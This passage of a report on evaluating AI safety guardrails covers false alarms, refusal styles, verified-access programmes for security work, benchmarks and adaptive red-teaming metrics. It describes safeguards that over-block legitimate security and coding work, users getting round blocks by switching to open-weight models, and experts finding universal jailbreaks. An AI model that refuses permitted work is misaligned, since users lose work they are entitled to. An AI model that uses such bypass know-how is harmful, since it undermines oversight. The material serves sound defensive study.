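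The ranking of scores seems to hold up better on unfamiliar data than the probabilities do. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict was right. On unfamiliar datasets, the best of them still had a calibration error of about 21%, but they were good at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones. A team that can review 500 cases a day can use such a ranking to choose the 500 most doubtful without relying on the probabilities.

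Even a low average calibration error would not be enough for the cost rule. An error of 1.5% is 15 times the 0.1% cut-off, and the average is a poor guide to accuracy at the cut-off. Checking accuracy there takes a lot of labelling, since 10,000 exchanges at the cut-off would contain only about ten harmful ones. A practical approach is to set the threshold by the false-positive rate on real traffic, then label as many exchanges just above it as the budget allows and compare the harmful share with the cost rule's cut-off.

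### False alarms over a long session

A low false-positive rate per exchange can still mean frequent interruptions for someone using an AI agent, which may go through hundreds of exchanges on one task. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n exchanges is

1 − (1 − f)^n

where f is the false-positive rate. At 0.05%, the chance over 200 exchanges is about 9.5%, and over 1,000 it is 39%. Keeping it to 1% over 200 exchanges would require a rate of about 0.005%, ten times lower.

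Errors within a session are usually not independent, because the exchanges share much of the same material. If a file of exploit code raises the score once, it may do so again each time the agent returns to it. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the security researcher van de Meer (2026) notes that Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a flag. Van de Meer ran into the safeguards several times while tracking down one bug in the FreeBSD operating system.

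Correlated errors concentrate false alarms on fewer people without changing the average number. Suppose 1% of sessions involve security work, each exchange in those sessions has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and no other session ever has one. The overall rate is still 0.05%. Only 1% of sessions are interrupted, compared with 9.5% under independence, but each of those sessions has ten false alarms on average. The tenth interruption is probably worse for a user than the first, so a developer should also count false alarms per session and per user.

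Correlation affects misses as well. An attacker who needs ten answers would rarely get past ten independent checks, but a universal jailbreak can defeat all ten in the same way.

### Comparing the responses to a flag

A refusal in an agent session may waste hours of work, so the choice of how to respond to a flag matters more there than in a chat. The table compares the main options. The last one changes the limits for a known user instead of responding to a particular flag.

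| Response | What a harmless user loses | What an attacker can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer, and perhaps the whole task | Nothing from that exchange |
| Partial answer | Detail, perhaps without knowing it | General information |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Some quality | Whatever the weaker model will provide |
| Advice to the guarded model | A little time, and perhaps some detail | A full answer, if the model ignores the advice |
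| Human review afterwards | Privacy | The full answer, though perhaps not a second one |
| Looser limits after verification | Time and privacy when applying | More help, with a false identity or a stolen account |

A fallback to a weaker model does the user little harm only if that model can do the job. When van de Meer's session was flagged, Opus 5.5 stopped answering, Opus 4.8 took over and a message explained the change. Users can switch this off, and the conversation then pauses instead. The wider the gap in ability between the main model and its substitute, the more the user loses from each false alarm, so a threshold that suited one pair of models may be too low for the next.

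Review after the fact suits harms that take many exchanges to carry out, because the first answer has already been sent by the time a reviewer reads it. Reviewing the 5,000 or so false alarms in the base-rate example would take more than 400 hours at five minutes each. The company also has to keep users' conversations until someone has read them.

### What users think of different refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how 480 people reacted to different kinds of refusal. Each participant put eight prepared questions to a set of chatbots and rated the responses on seven-point scales, including how helpful and how frustrating they were. The questions sounded neutral, such as a request for classic jokes, and the researchers assigned each a harmless or malicious motive. The chatbots gave one of five kinds of response: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason,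 a refusal with an offer of related information, a partial answer or a full answer.

Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial answers lowered positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did, relative to full answers. Refusals that gave a reason or an alternative fell in between. Ratings depended most on whether the response matched the participant's expectations, and almost not at all on the assigned motive.

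Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. The ratings don't justify so strong a conclusion, because participants also preferred full answers when their assigned motive was malicious. User satisfaction helps estimate the harm from a false alarm, but not the harm from a miss.

The partial answers were also deliberately vague and didn't indicate that anything was missing. A nurse who received one about a drug interaction might take it for the whole answer. Telling users what was left out would be more honest, but may be less popular. The closest option in the study, an open refusal with related information, did worse than the vague answer.

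All the participants were in the United States and playing a role, and each question received a single prepared response. The results may not apply to professionals who get the same refusal every day. Zheng and colleagues also found that the nine language models they tested rarely gave partial answers, and that the reward models used to train such systems often scored partial answers lowest. A developer who wants partial answers will probably have to train the model to give them.

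### Advising the guarded model instead of blocking it

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, propose GuardAdvisor, a guard that never blocks anything. It labels each input and writes a short explanation of any concern. The system puts the explanation before the user's question and lets the guarded model answer under its own policy. Some of the advice concerns harmless questions. For example, if a user asks for a live weather forecast, GuardAdvisor warns that the model can't look one up.

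GuardAdvisor judged 95.1% of harmless inputs and 86.0% of harmful ones correctly. WildGuard, which had the simpler task of choosing between two labels, scored 91.7% on harmless inputs and 89.1% on harmful ones. Before further training on more varied and better balanced data, GuardAdvisor caught 97.8% of harmful inputs but judged only 69.0% of harmless ones correctly. If unnecessary advice does little damage, a setting closer to that earlier version is better under the cost rule.

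Advice can also make answers worse. In the tests on noisy text, such as questions full of typing errors, GPT-4o-mini's answers with advice from GPT-4o lost to its unaided answers in 59% of comparisons and won in 39%. With GuardAdvisor's advice, they won 63% and lost 34%. On questions that test honesty, answers with GuardAdvisor's advice won 69% of comparisons.

The method adds little delay. Responses took 2% to 3% longer when 0.1% of inputs were harmful, and 8% to 10% longer when 10% were harmful.

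These results show that good advice can improve answers to harmless questions. The claim that it also reduces over-refusal is based on two worked examples, a piece of romantic fiction and a question about reproductive health. The main experiments don't measure how often a model given advice answers harmful requests. An attacker who can get a model to ignore its safety training may also be able to get it to ignore the advice, so advice is a poor substitute for blocking where one miss could be catastrophic. It is better suited to mild or ambiguous risks.

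### Looser limits for verified users

None of these responses resolves cases where a legitimate request and a malicious one have the same text. Knowing who is asking can help, because it changes the probability of harm. If verified security professionals are a tenth as likely as other users to have a harmful purpose, the odds of harm at any given score are also a tenth as high. With the costs used earlier, the raw threshold for them would rise from 0.99 to 0.999.

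Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Verified users get looser safeguards in one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes as follows.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
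| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review | None |

Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain off limits in every tier. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their work and meet security requirements such as multi-factor authentication, which make it harder for an attacker to take over an approved account. Approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

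OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduces classifier-based refusals for vetted defenders. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, members still get some refusals. Individuals can lose their approval if they turn off the required account security, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this wider access with Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations.

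### The dispute over verified access

Anthropic argues that much security work is dual use and that no classifier can yet reliably tell defenders from attackers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls building safeguards that are both strong and precise enough "a major challenge". Until such safeguards exist, verification lets some defenders use capabilities that Anthropic would otherwise withhold from everyone.

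Some of the people it blocks agree. Van de Meer, who applied after the interruption, writes that he would have been more worried without a barrier. A defensive researcher at AppSec Santa (2026), who was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon, describes the programme as "the front door Anthropic built" for people who do this work under their own names.

Critics object first to the lost time. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), of the security company Cisco Talos, argues that a refusal during a live attack forces an analyst back to manual work while the attacker carries on. His main example is the AI company Hugging Face, which was investigating a breach of its systems in July 2026 when its usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic work. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often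 their models refuse and keep a less restricted one ready. Even a two-day review is too slow for someone who discovers during an incident that they need access.

Techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a software developer's complaint about being blocked while working on their own product. Claude Code had found a security flaw in the product and fixed it with one line, but the safeguards then stopped further work. The developer objected to waiting for approval, handing over an identity document and giving up exemptions from data retention, and argued that criminals don't need to ask for approval. They finished the job with an open-weight model, GLM 5.3.

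KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) notes that this is one person's experience and that the post doesn't name the Claude model involved. It also points out that Anthropic's rules explicitly allow people to test systems they own, but the filter can't determine who owns the code.

Anthropic has partly addressed the complaint about delay. In October it aimed to decide applications within seven business days, and it has since cut the target for Defense Access to two days. The privacy problem is harder to solve. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, but security work often contains details of flaws that the customer has not yet fixed. Organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*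 (Kovacs, 2026) describes a planned system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would combine zero data retention with automated monitoring.

The identity check creates a separate set of sensitive records. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a contractor, Persona, holds the documents and selfies and may use them only for verification and fraud prevention. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* adds that the process may create and store a template of the user's face. People who can't or won't provide these details keep the default safeguards, as do some organisations that Anthropic considers too risky, for example because they mainly serve military or intelligence customers.

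The argument that criminals can use open models instead is strongest for tasks those models already do well. GLM 5.3 could confirm and fix the developer's flaw, so blocking Claude on that task probably did little to hinder an attacker. The argument is weaker for tasks that only the most capable models can do. Those tasks have the greatest potential for harm and give an AI developer the most reason to ask who the user is.

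Verification makes sense for penetration testing, but it is a poor remedy for false alarms on ordinary secure coding, which Anthropic says should not require it. Flagging that work is a classifier error under the company's own policy, and asking users for a passport puts the burden of correcting the error on them.

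## Testing on harmless and unfamiliar inputs

Developers can find false alarms by running the guardrail on a prepared set of harmless prompts that look harmful, which shows what kinds of harmless request it wrongly flags. They can also run a silent trial, in which the guardrail scores live traffic and logs its flags but blocks nothing, to see how often real users would run into a false alarm. Neither test reveals much about kinds of input it doesn't include, so developers also have to test on inputs unlike anything in the guardrail's training data.

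### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The best-known prepared set is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. Artificial Analysis describes it as having 250 safe prompts that contain words common in unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt asks how not to "bomb" a test at school. A guard that reacts to keywords does badly on such prompts.

Researchers still use XSTest in 2026. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports that ARBITER wrongly flagged 12 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (4.80%). With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8%, so another guardrail that flagged nine or ten might be no better.

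OR-Bench, the 2024 set behind the correlation discussed earlier, is far larger. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes it as containing 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, a smaller set of hard prompts, and toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything. Automatic generation made this size possible, but the prompts reflect what a language model produces when asked for suspicious-looking questions.

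Newer test sets are meant to be more realistic or more specialised. *BioTIER* (2026) covers biology, where useful knowledge is especially hard to separate from dangerous knowledge. It also describes two sets from 2025, FalseReject, which covers 44 safety categories and comes with training data, and FORTRESS, which gives each adversarial prompt a harmless counterpart. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) also pairs harmless and harmful prompts on the same subject.

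*SSP-Bench* (2026) generates questions from Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics and from older harmless test prompts. Its instructions specify mostly short questions of 8 to 15 words, without justifications such as "for my thesis", because real users rarely explain themselves. A developer would learn little from a set full of such justifications about how the guardrail treats a nurse who asks without giving a reason.

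None of these sets can show how often users will meet a false alarm, because that also depends on how many real requests resemble the test prompts. A 5% error rate on XSTest would matter a great deal if a tenth of real requests resembled its prompts, but very little if one in 10,000 did. XSTest prompts are also short and stand alone, so a guardrail can do well on them and still fail on a long document, as some of the probes discussed earlier did.

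A public set also becomes less informative once developers use it to build the guardrail. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds partly to keep refusals on OR-Bench from rising by more than five percentage points. That is a sensible use of the set, but a later OR-Bench score would partly reflect that limit.

The choice of metric can hide over-blocking too. Suppose one guard blocks all 200 unsafe XSTest prompts but also blocks 25 safe ones, while another blocks 178 unsafe prompts and no safe ones. Both have an F1 score of about 94%, although the first blocks a tenth of the safe prompts.

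### Silent trials on live traffic

A silent trial uses real requests, in the proportions people send them. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it produced the 0.05% rate used in the earlier examples.

Public conversations are an imperfect substitute for live traffic. When set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the two earlier Anthropic systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic, so a developer can't apply the same correction to every classifier.

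Silent trials can also find simple mistakes quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's work for signs of fabricated content. On the monitor's first silent run, a star-rating field shared by about ten sources triggered a rule against repeated text, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor raised no flags in the 26-day trial that followed.

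Their offline test had not revealed the problem because it contained only four harmless cases, and the monitor passed all of them. The 26 days without a false alarm are also weaker evidence than they may seem. If days are independent, a monitor that raises a false alarm on one day in nine still has about a 5% chance of raising none in 26 days.

A silent trial reveals little about misses, because reviewers normally check only the exchanges that the guardrail flags. Since the guardrail blocks nothing, users don't rephrase their requests or give up, and attackers have no reason to adapt. A conversation that a real block would have ended can continue and produce several more flags. The traffic also excludes people who left because an earlier version blocked them too often.

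Anthropic's trial included the Christmas holidays, when students and researchers may ask fewer scientific questions than usual, so a trial in term time might have found a higher rate.

### How many exchanges a trial needs

The required sample depends on how rare flags are and how precise the estimate has to be. If p is the expected rate, d the acceptable margin of error and z the multiplier for the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), then

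n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

To estimate a rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points, p is 0.0005 and d is 0.0001. The formula gives

n = 3.84 × 0.0005 × 0.9995 / 0.0001² ≈ 192,000 exchanges

A sample of that size should produce about 96 flags, few enough for people to review. They need to do so because the formula estimates the share of exchanges flagged, whether or not the flags are correct.

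A benchmark of a few hundred prompts is much too small to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.05%. Even if XSTest's 250 safe prompts were a random sample of real traffic, a guardrail with that rate would have an 88% chance of flagging none of them. A perfect score would not prove that the rate was that low, because if a test of n cases produces no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. For 250 prompts, that limit is 1.2%, which is 24 times 0.05%.

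The 5,000 Claude.ai conversations that Sharma and colleagues sampled in 2025 would also be too few to measure a flag rate of 0.05% reliably. They would contain two or three flags, and the margin of error would be about 0.06 percentage points, which is larger than the rate.

The formula assumes independent exchanges, but one user's exchanges tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes m exchanges and the correlation between their flags is ρ, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

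1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 exchanges per user and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, which raises the total to about 557,000. The developer could instead take only one exchange from each user, but then someone who asks one question a month would count as much as someone who uses the model all day.

Comparing two guardrails takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.05% to 0.04%, a developer would need about 700,000 independent exchanges for each version. Running both versions on the same traffic reduces this number, because the developer only has to compare the exchanges that the two versions classify differently.

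### A self-harm detector outside its training data

A large test sample doesn't help if it resembles the training data more than real use. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, show how misleading such a test can be. They built a self-harm detector from 40,000 Reddit posts, taking positive examples from a forum about suicide and negative ones from a forum for teenagers. On the tenth of the posts they kept for testing, the detector reached 97.15% accuracy, with 96.03% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.77%.

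They then tested the detector on 20,000 prompts and responses from internal chatbot logs. Accuracy rose to 99.35% only because almost all of the entries were harmless. The published percentages imply that 89 entries concerned self-harm. The detector caught 32, missed 57 and flagged 74 harmless entries, so about 70% of its flags were wrong.

The main problem on the logs seems to be missed self-harm content, since recall fell from 96% on Reddit to 36%. Zhang and Ren conclude instead that false refusals make such detectors almost unusable, but the false-positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit, at 0.37%. Precision fell from 98% to 30% because about half of the Reddit test posts concerned self-harm, compared with fewer than one in 200 log entries. If recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same as on Reddit, precision on the logs would have been only about 20%.

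The researchers had two hypotheses about the cause: that text written by a language model differs from text written by people, and that people use chatbots for a much wider range of subjects than the two forums cover. They count five experiments but don't number them, and the test on chatbot data appears to be one of the five.

To test the first hypothesis, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and reran the original detector on the paraphrases. Paraphrasing raised the share of self-harm posts the detector missed from 4% to 30%, but barely changed the false-positive rate, which went from 1.77% to 1.87%.

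In another experiment, Zhang and Ren measured how similar the paraphrases were to the original posts. More than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8, which they take as proof that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. But in one of their examples, the paraphrase leaves out more than half of a despairing post, including the part about feeling alone, and still scores 0.91. Some of the extra misses may have occurred because the paraphrases removed the evidence of distress.

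Results on a separate benchmark of 6,000 user submissions also cast some doubt on the first hypothesis. If machine-written text were the main difficulty, the detector should have done worse on chatbot answers than on users' questions. It caught 62.5% of the self-harm content in the answers but only 12.5% in the questions, though each figure depends on very few cases.

The last two experiments tested remedies based on the second hypothesis. Zhang and Ren ran the original detector on the chatbot logs, had people check what it flagged, and trained two new detectors using a varied selection of the false alarms. One detector treated the false alarms as a third class, alongside the self-harm posts and the teenagers' posts. The other had only two classes, the self-harm posts and the false alarms.

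| Detector | False-positive rate on its own test set | Self-harm log entries missed (of 89) | Harmless log entries flagged | Precision on the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.77% | 57 | 74 | 30% |
| Three classes | 2.00% | 6 | 18 | 82% |
| Two classes, with chatbot data | 1.62% | 4 | 28 | 75% |

Both remedies greatly reduced both kinds of error on the logs but required a round of human labelling. The three-class detector had a slightly higher false-positive rate on its own test set, and Zhang and Ren warn that such models need more tuning and may overfit. The two-class detector caught two more self-harm entries in the logs but raised ten more false alarms. It also flagged 1.02% of the harmless background texts in the user submissions, compared with 0.24% for the three-class detector and 0.87% for the original. Leaving out the teenagers' posts may have removed useful examples of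 harmless personal writing.

The improvement on the logs may be exaggerated, because the new training examples came from the same logs and Zhang and Ren don't say whether they kept them apart from the test entries. The user submissions are a better check. Of eight questions about self-harm, the original detector caught one, the two-class detector six and the three-class detector all eight. False alarms on the submitted questions fell from 37 with the original detector to 14 with the two-class detector and 19 with the three-class detector.

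The remedies seem to work, but they don't show which hypothesis is right, because the logs added new subjects and machine-written text at the same time. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases by keeping only the items on which all five labellers agreed.

### Ten guard models on new prompts

General-purpose guards can also lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. The table shows accuracy for five of the ten.

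| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | All harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

Qwen3Guard scored highest on the public prompts, but its score dropped the most on the new ones, by 57.2 points. The smaller Granite model dropped by 6.5 points, and Young calls it the best at generalising. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points either way, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

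Some guards' accuracy fell partly because the new set has a smaller share of harmless prompts. The public set has about 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and only 10 harmless. A guard that allowed everything would score 38% on the first and 7% on the second. Llama Guard 3 8B, which allows most prompts, fell by 26 points, and it would have fallen by about 24 even if its error rates had been identical on both sets.

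The mix can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop. Its published scores imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the new harmful ones. The new set also doesn't show which guard is best overall, because a guard that flagged every prompt would score 93%. The smaller Granite model did fairly well on the new set partly because it flags prompts readily, and it wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts in the full comparison.

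Young suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts. This is possible, since many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, but Young concedes that the study can't prove it. Most of the new prompts also present a request as research or business, whereas many of the public ones are openly harmful, so a guard could do worse on the new prompts even if it had memorised none of the public ones.

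Some of the labels are debatable too. Young's examples of new attacks include a bereaved customer asking for a late refund and a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Many safety policies would allow both. The annotators agreed closely, but the guards were trained on other policies, so some of the guards' "errors" reflect differences in policy.

A better test for memorisation would use new prompts that match the public ones in subject, style and mix. A guard that had memorised the public prompts' wording should do worse on the new ones, while one that only struggles with business language should not.

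Two guards in the comparison sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron Safety Guard did this in 13.6% of cases and the smaller Granite model in 11.1%. An accuracy score can hide this failure, so a developer should count missing verdicts separately and decide in advance whether the system treats them as flags.

### Recognising the source instead of the harm

A guard may also score highly on public benchmarks by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from, even if it hasn't memorised any prompts. Datasets have recognisable styles, and many contain only harmful or only harmless examples, so identifying the dataset is often enough to label the prompt correctly.

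In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how well activation probes detect jailbreaks, prompt injections and other harmful requests in datasets they weren't trained on. He used 17 datasets, 11 of which had only one kind of label. With an ordinary random split, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

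A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so the shortcut was available, though this doesn't prove the probes relied on it. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed dataset-specific, performance hardly changed, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better also failed to close the gap.

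The probe flagged 0.8% of harmless emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't, though the two figures come from different samples of the emails. A company that tested its guardrail only on familiar kinds of email could therefore greatly underestimate over-blocking on unfamiliar ones.

Averages across sources can hide failures just as serious. Fomin also prompted Llama to act as a security analyst and look for hidden instructions. It caught 93% of the attacks and flagged 18.9% of harmless texts overall, but it flagged 91.1% of one set of harmless emails.

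### Prompts, reasoning and answers

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives guardrails another unfamiliar kind of text to judge. The TRACE benchmark of August 2026, whose prompt scores were given earlier, covers prompts, reasoning and answers. Wu and colleagues gave its prompts to four reasoning models, two with safety training and two altered to remove refusals. They kept 5,000 sets of all three texts and ran the same 18 guards on them. The table gives the guards' F1 scores.

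| Guard | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |

Fourteen of the guards scored highest on prompts, lower on answers and lowest on reasoning. The difference in averages overstates the difficulty of reasoning, because 57% of prompts are unsafe but only 46% of reasoning texts are. That change in mix alone would lower the score of a guard that flagged everything from about 73% to 63%. But the better guards did perform worse on reasoning even after allowing for the mix. PolyGuard's score fell by nearly nine points, whereas the change in mix would have lowered its score by about two if its error rates had stayed the same.

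Even the best guards raised far more false alarms than would be acceptable in a large chatbot. PolyGuard flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones. On reasoning, YuFeng-XGuard flagged 15.8% of safe texts and missed 13.7% of unsafe ones. These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.05% rate on live traffic, because the benchmark covers nine broad categories of harm and the live trial covered a narrow policy.

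Nearly all the guards had higher F1 scores on Chinese prompts than on English ones. They may handle Chinese better, but a larger share of unsafe examples among the Chinese prompts would also raise F1. A report comparing languages should therefore give false-positive and miss rates for each language.

TRACE takes its unsafe prompts from one dataset and its safe prompts from another, so a guard could partly tell them apart by style. Three language models chose most of the labels by majority vote and may have mislabelled disguised text. The two ShieldGemma models had identical scores on a group of encoded attack prompts, which suggests that both flagged everything. If so, only about 31% of those prompts are labelled unsafe, although all came from a collection of attacks.

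ShieldGemma's results also vary widely between tests. Wu and colleagues found that it blocked far too much, while Young found that the 9-billion-parameter version allowed 95.9% of harmless prompts and caught only 32.2% of harmful ones. The instructions given to the guard may partly explain the difference. In Young's study, the smaller version's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the prompt template. Developers should test a guard with the exact template and policy they intend to use.

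### A procedure for testing on unfamiliar data

A developer can test for several kinds of unfamiliarity by leaving each one out of training in turn:

1. Fix the policy, the prompt template and the rule for setting the threshold before the test. Keep one test set sealed until the end, because a set that has guided retraining no longer measures performance on unfamiliar data.

2. Hold out whole sources. Train without one dataset, test on it, and repeat for the others. This takes minutes per dataset for a simple probe, but for a large guard it may be practical only with a few groups of datasets. Datasets built in the same way belong in the same group, and each group should contain both harmless and harmful examples.

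3. Hold out languages. Remove all the examples in one language, along with any training examples that are translations of the test prompts. Native speakers should write some of the test, since translated prompts may keep the style of the original.

4. Hold out topics. *ExpGuard*, which presents a guard for finance, medicine and law, argues that existing guards concentrate on general conversation and leave models exposed in fields with a lot of technical vocabulary. People who work in the field should supply the harmless questions, including the ones that sound alarming to outsiders.

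5. Hold out time periods. Train on data up to a certain date and test on what came later. A random split would let the classifier learn from next month's requests before being tested on this month's.

6. Run a silent trial with a sample large enough for the expected rate, and have people review the flags. Repeat it at a different time of year if the users' work is seasonal.

7. Report every group separately, with the number of harmless and harmful examples, the false-positive rate, recall and a confidence interval for each rate. If the guardrail flags none of 600 independent harmless medical questions, the developer can say that its false-positive rate on similar questions is probably below 0.5%. Supporting a claim of 0.05% would take about 6,000 questions without a single flag.

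## Testing against determined attackers

Unlike the inputs in the previous section, an attacker's inputs change in response to the guardrail. Defences that stop nearly every attack in a fixed set often fail when testers study them and adapt their attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks for 7,826 harmful purposes. The models stopped almost all the attacks that relied on a fixed disguise, and most of the attacks that succeeded were adaptive.

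Developers therefore need both kinds of test. A fixed set of attacks is useful as a regression test, to check that an update hasn't made an old attack work again. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra, then attacked the model again with its newest automated red-teaming tools. Only the second kind of test gives much evidence of how well a guardrail would resist a determined attacker. It works best when testers can see what the guardrail blocks, have time to revise their attempts and earn more for a better attack.

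They should also attack the complete product, since software errors like the one described earlier can let attacks through. Saved attacks should be handled as carefully as other test data. For example, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and text classifiers using only attacks by people whose work had never been used to train classifiers.

### Units of resistance

The simplest measure is the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI reports that on its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5%. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement on those attacks, but this doesn't show how long someone would need to find a new one.

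The testing company Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, this is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini. Real attempts are not independent, since some repeat the same mistake and others build on what the attacker has learned.

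Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines resistance to common attacks with willingness to answer harmless requests. The index penalises a model that refuses everything, but a change in the combined score may not show which of the two has changed. Because the attacks are common, a good score shows only that a model meets a minimum standard.

Breaches per thousand attempts is a better measure for adaptive testing, because it accounts for some systems receiving more attacks than others. But attempts vary in how much work they take. Anthropic's production system received about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. A tester who sends thousands of small variations by script will lower the breach rate even though the guardrail is no stronger.

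The count also depends on whose attempts are included. Cunningham and colleagues included only participants for whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of queries, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. The filter is sensible, but it could also exclude someone whose attacks rarely triggered the classifiers.

The time experts take to find a breach is a closer measure of the effort an attack takes. It depends heavily on who the experts are, and participants in Anthropic's programme reported their own times. Systems with similar breach rates can also differ in how long a breach takes to find. Anthropic's two-stage cascade had almost the same breach rate as the earlier exchange classifier, but its breaches took less time to find, at 33 hours on average.

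Testers can also measure a model's resistance in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

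These units are not enough without a measure of breadth, the range of requests that one attack unlocks. Suppose testers try 100 attacks on eight questions each. The success rate is 1% whether only one attack works and gets all eight answers, or eight attacks get one answer each. The first result is much worse because someone can reuse the same method throughout a long project. Anthropic therefore counts an attack as a breach only if it gets answers to most of the questions, and its programme cut the rewards for narrow attacks.

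### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests safeguards for several leading developers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compares the biology safeguards of two systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

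The improvement varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies put most of their effort into biological misuse, and some of their extra classifiers cover only that. UK AISI also points out that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking legitimate work.

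A more capable model is not automatically harder to attack. Across the models in one public competition, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work the developer has put into its defences.

In a more recent cybersecurity test, the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This time can't be used to rank the chatbot against the system that took seven hours, because the subject and the model were both different.

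These times are for a practised team. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer to develop a comparable attack, but a novice who obtains a finished one needs almost no time. Automation can also reduce the work. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A figure in expert hours should therefore come with a date and a description of the experts' tools.

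### Thirteen breaches against two

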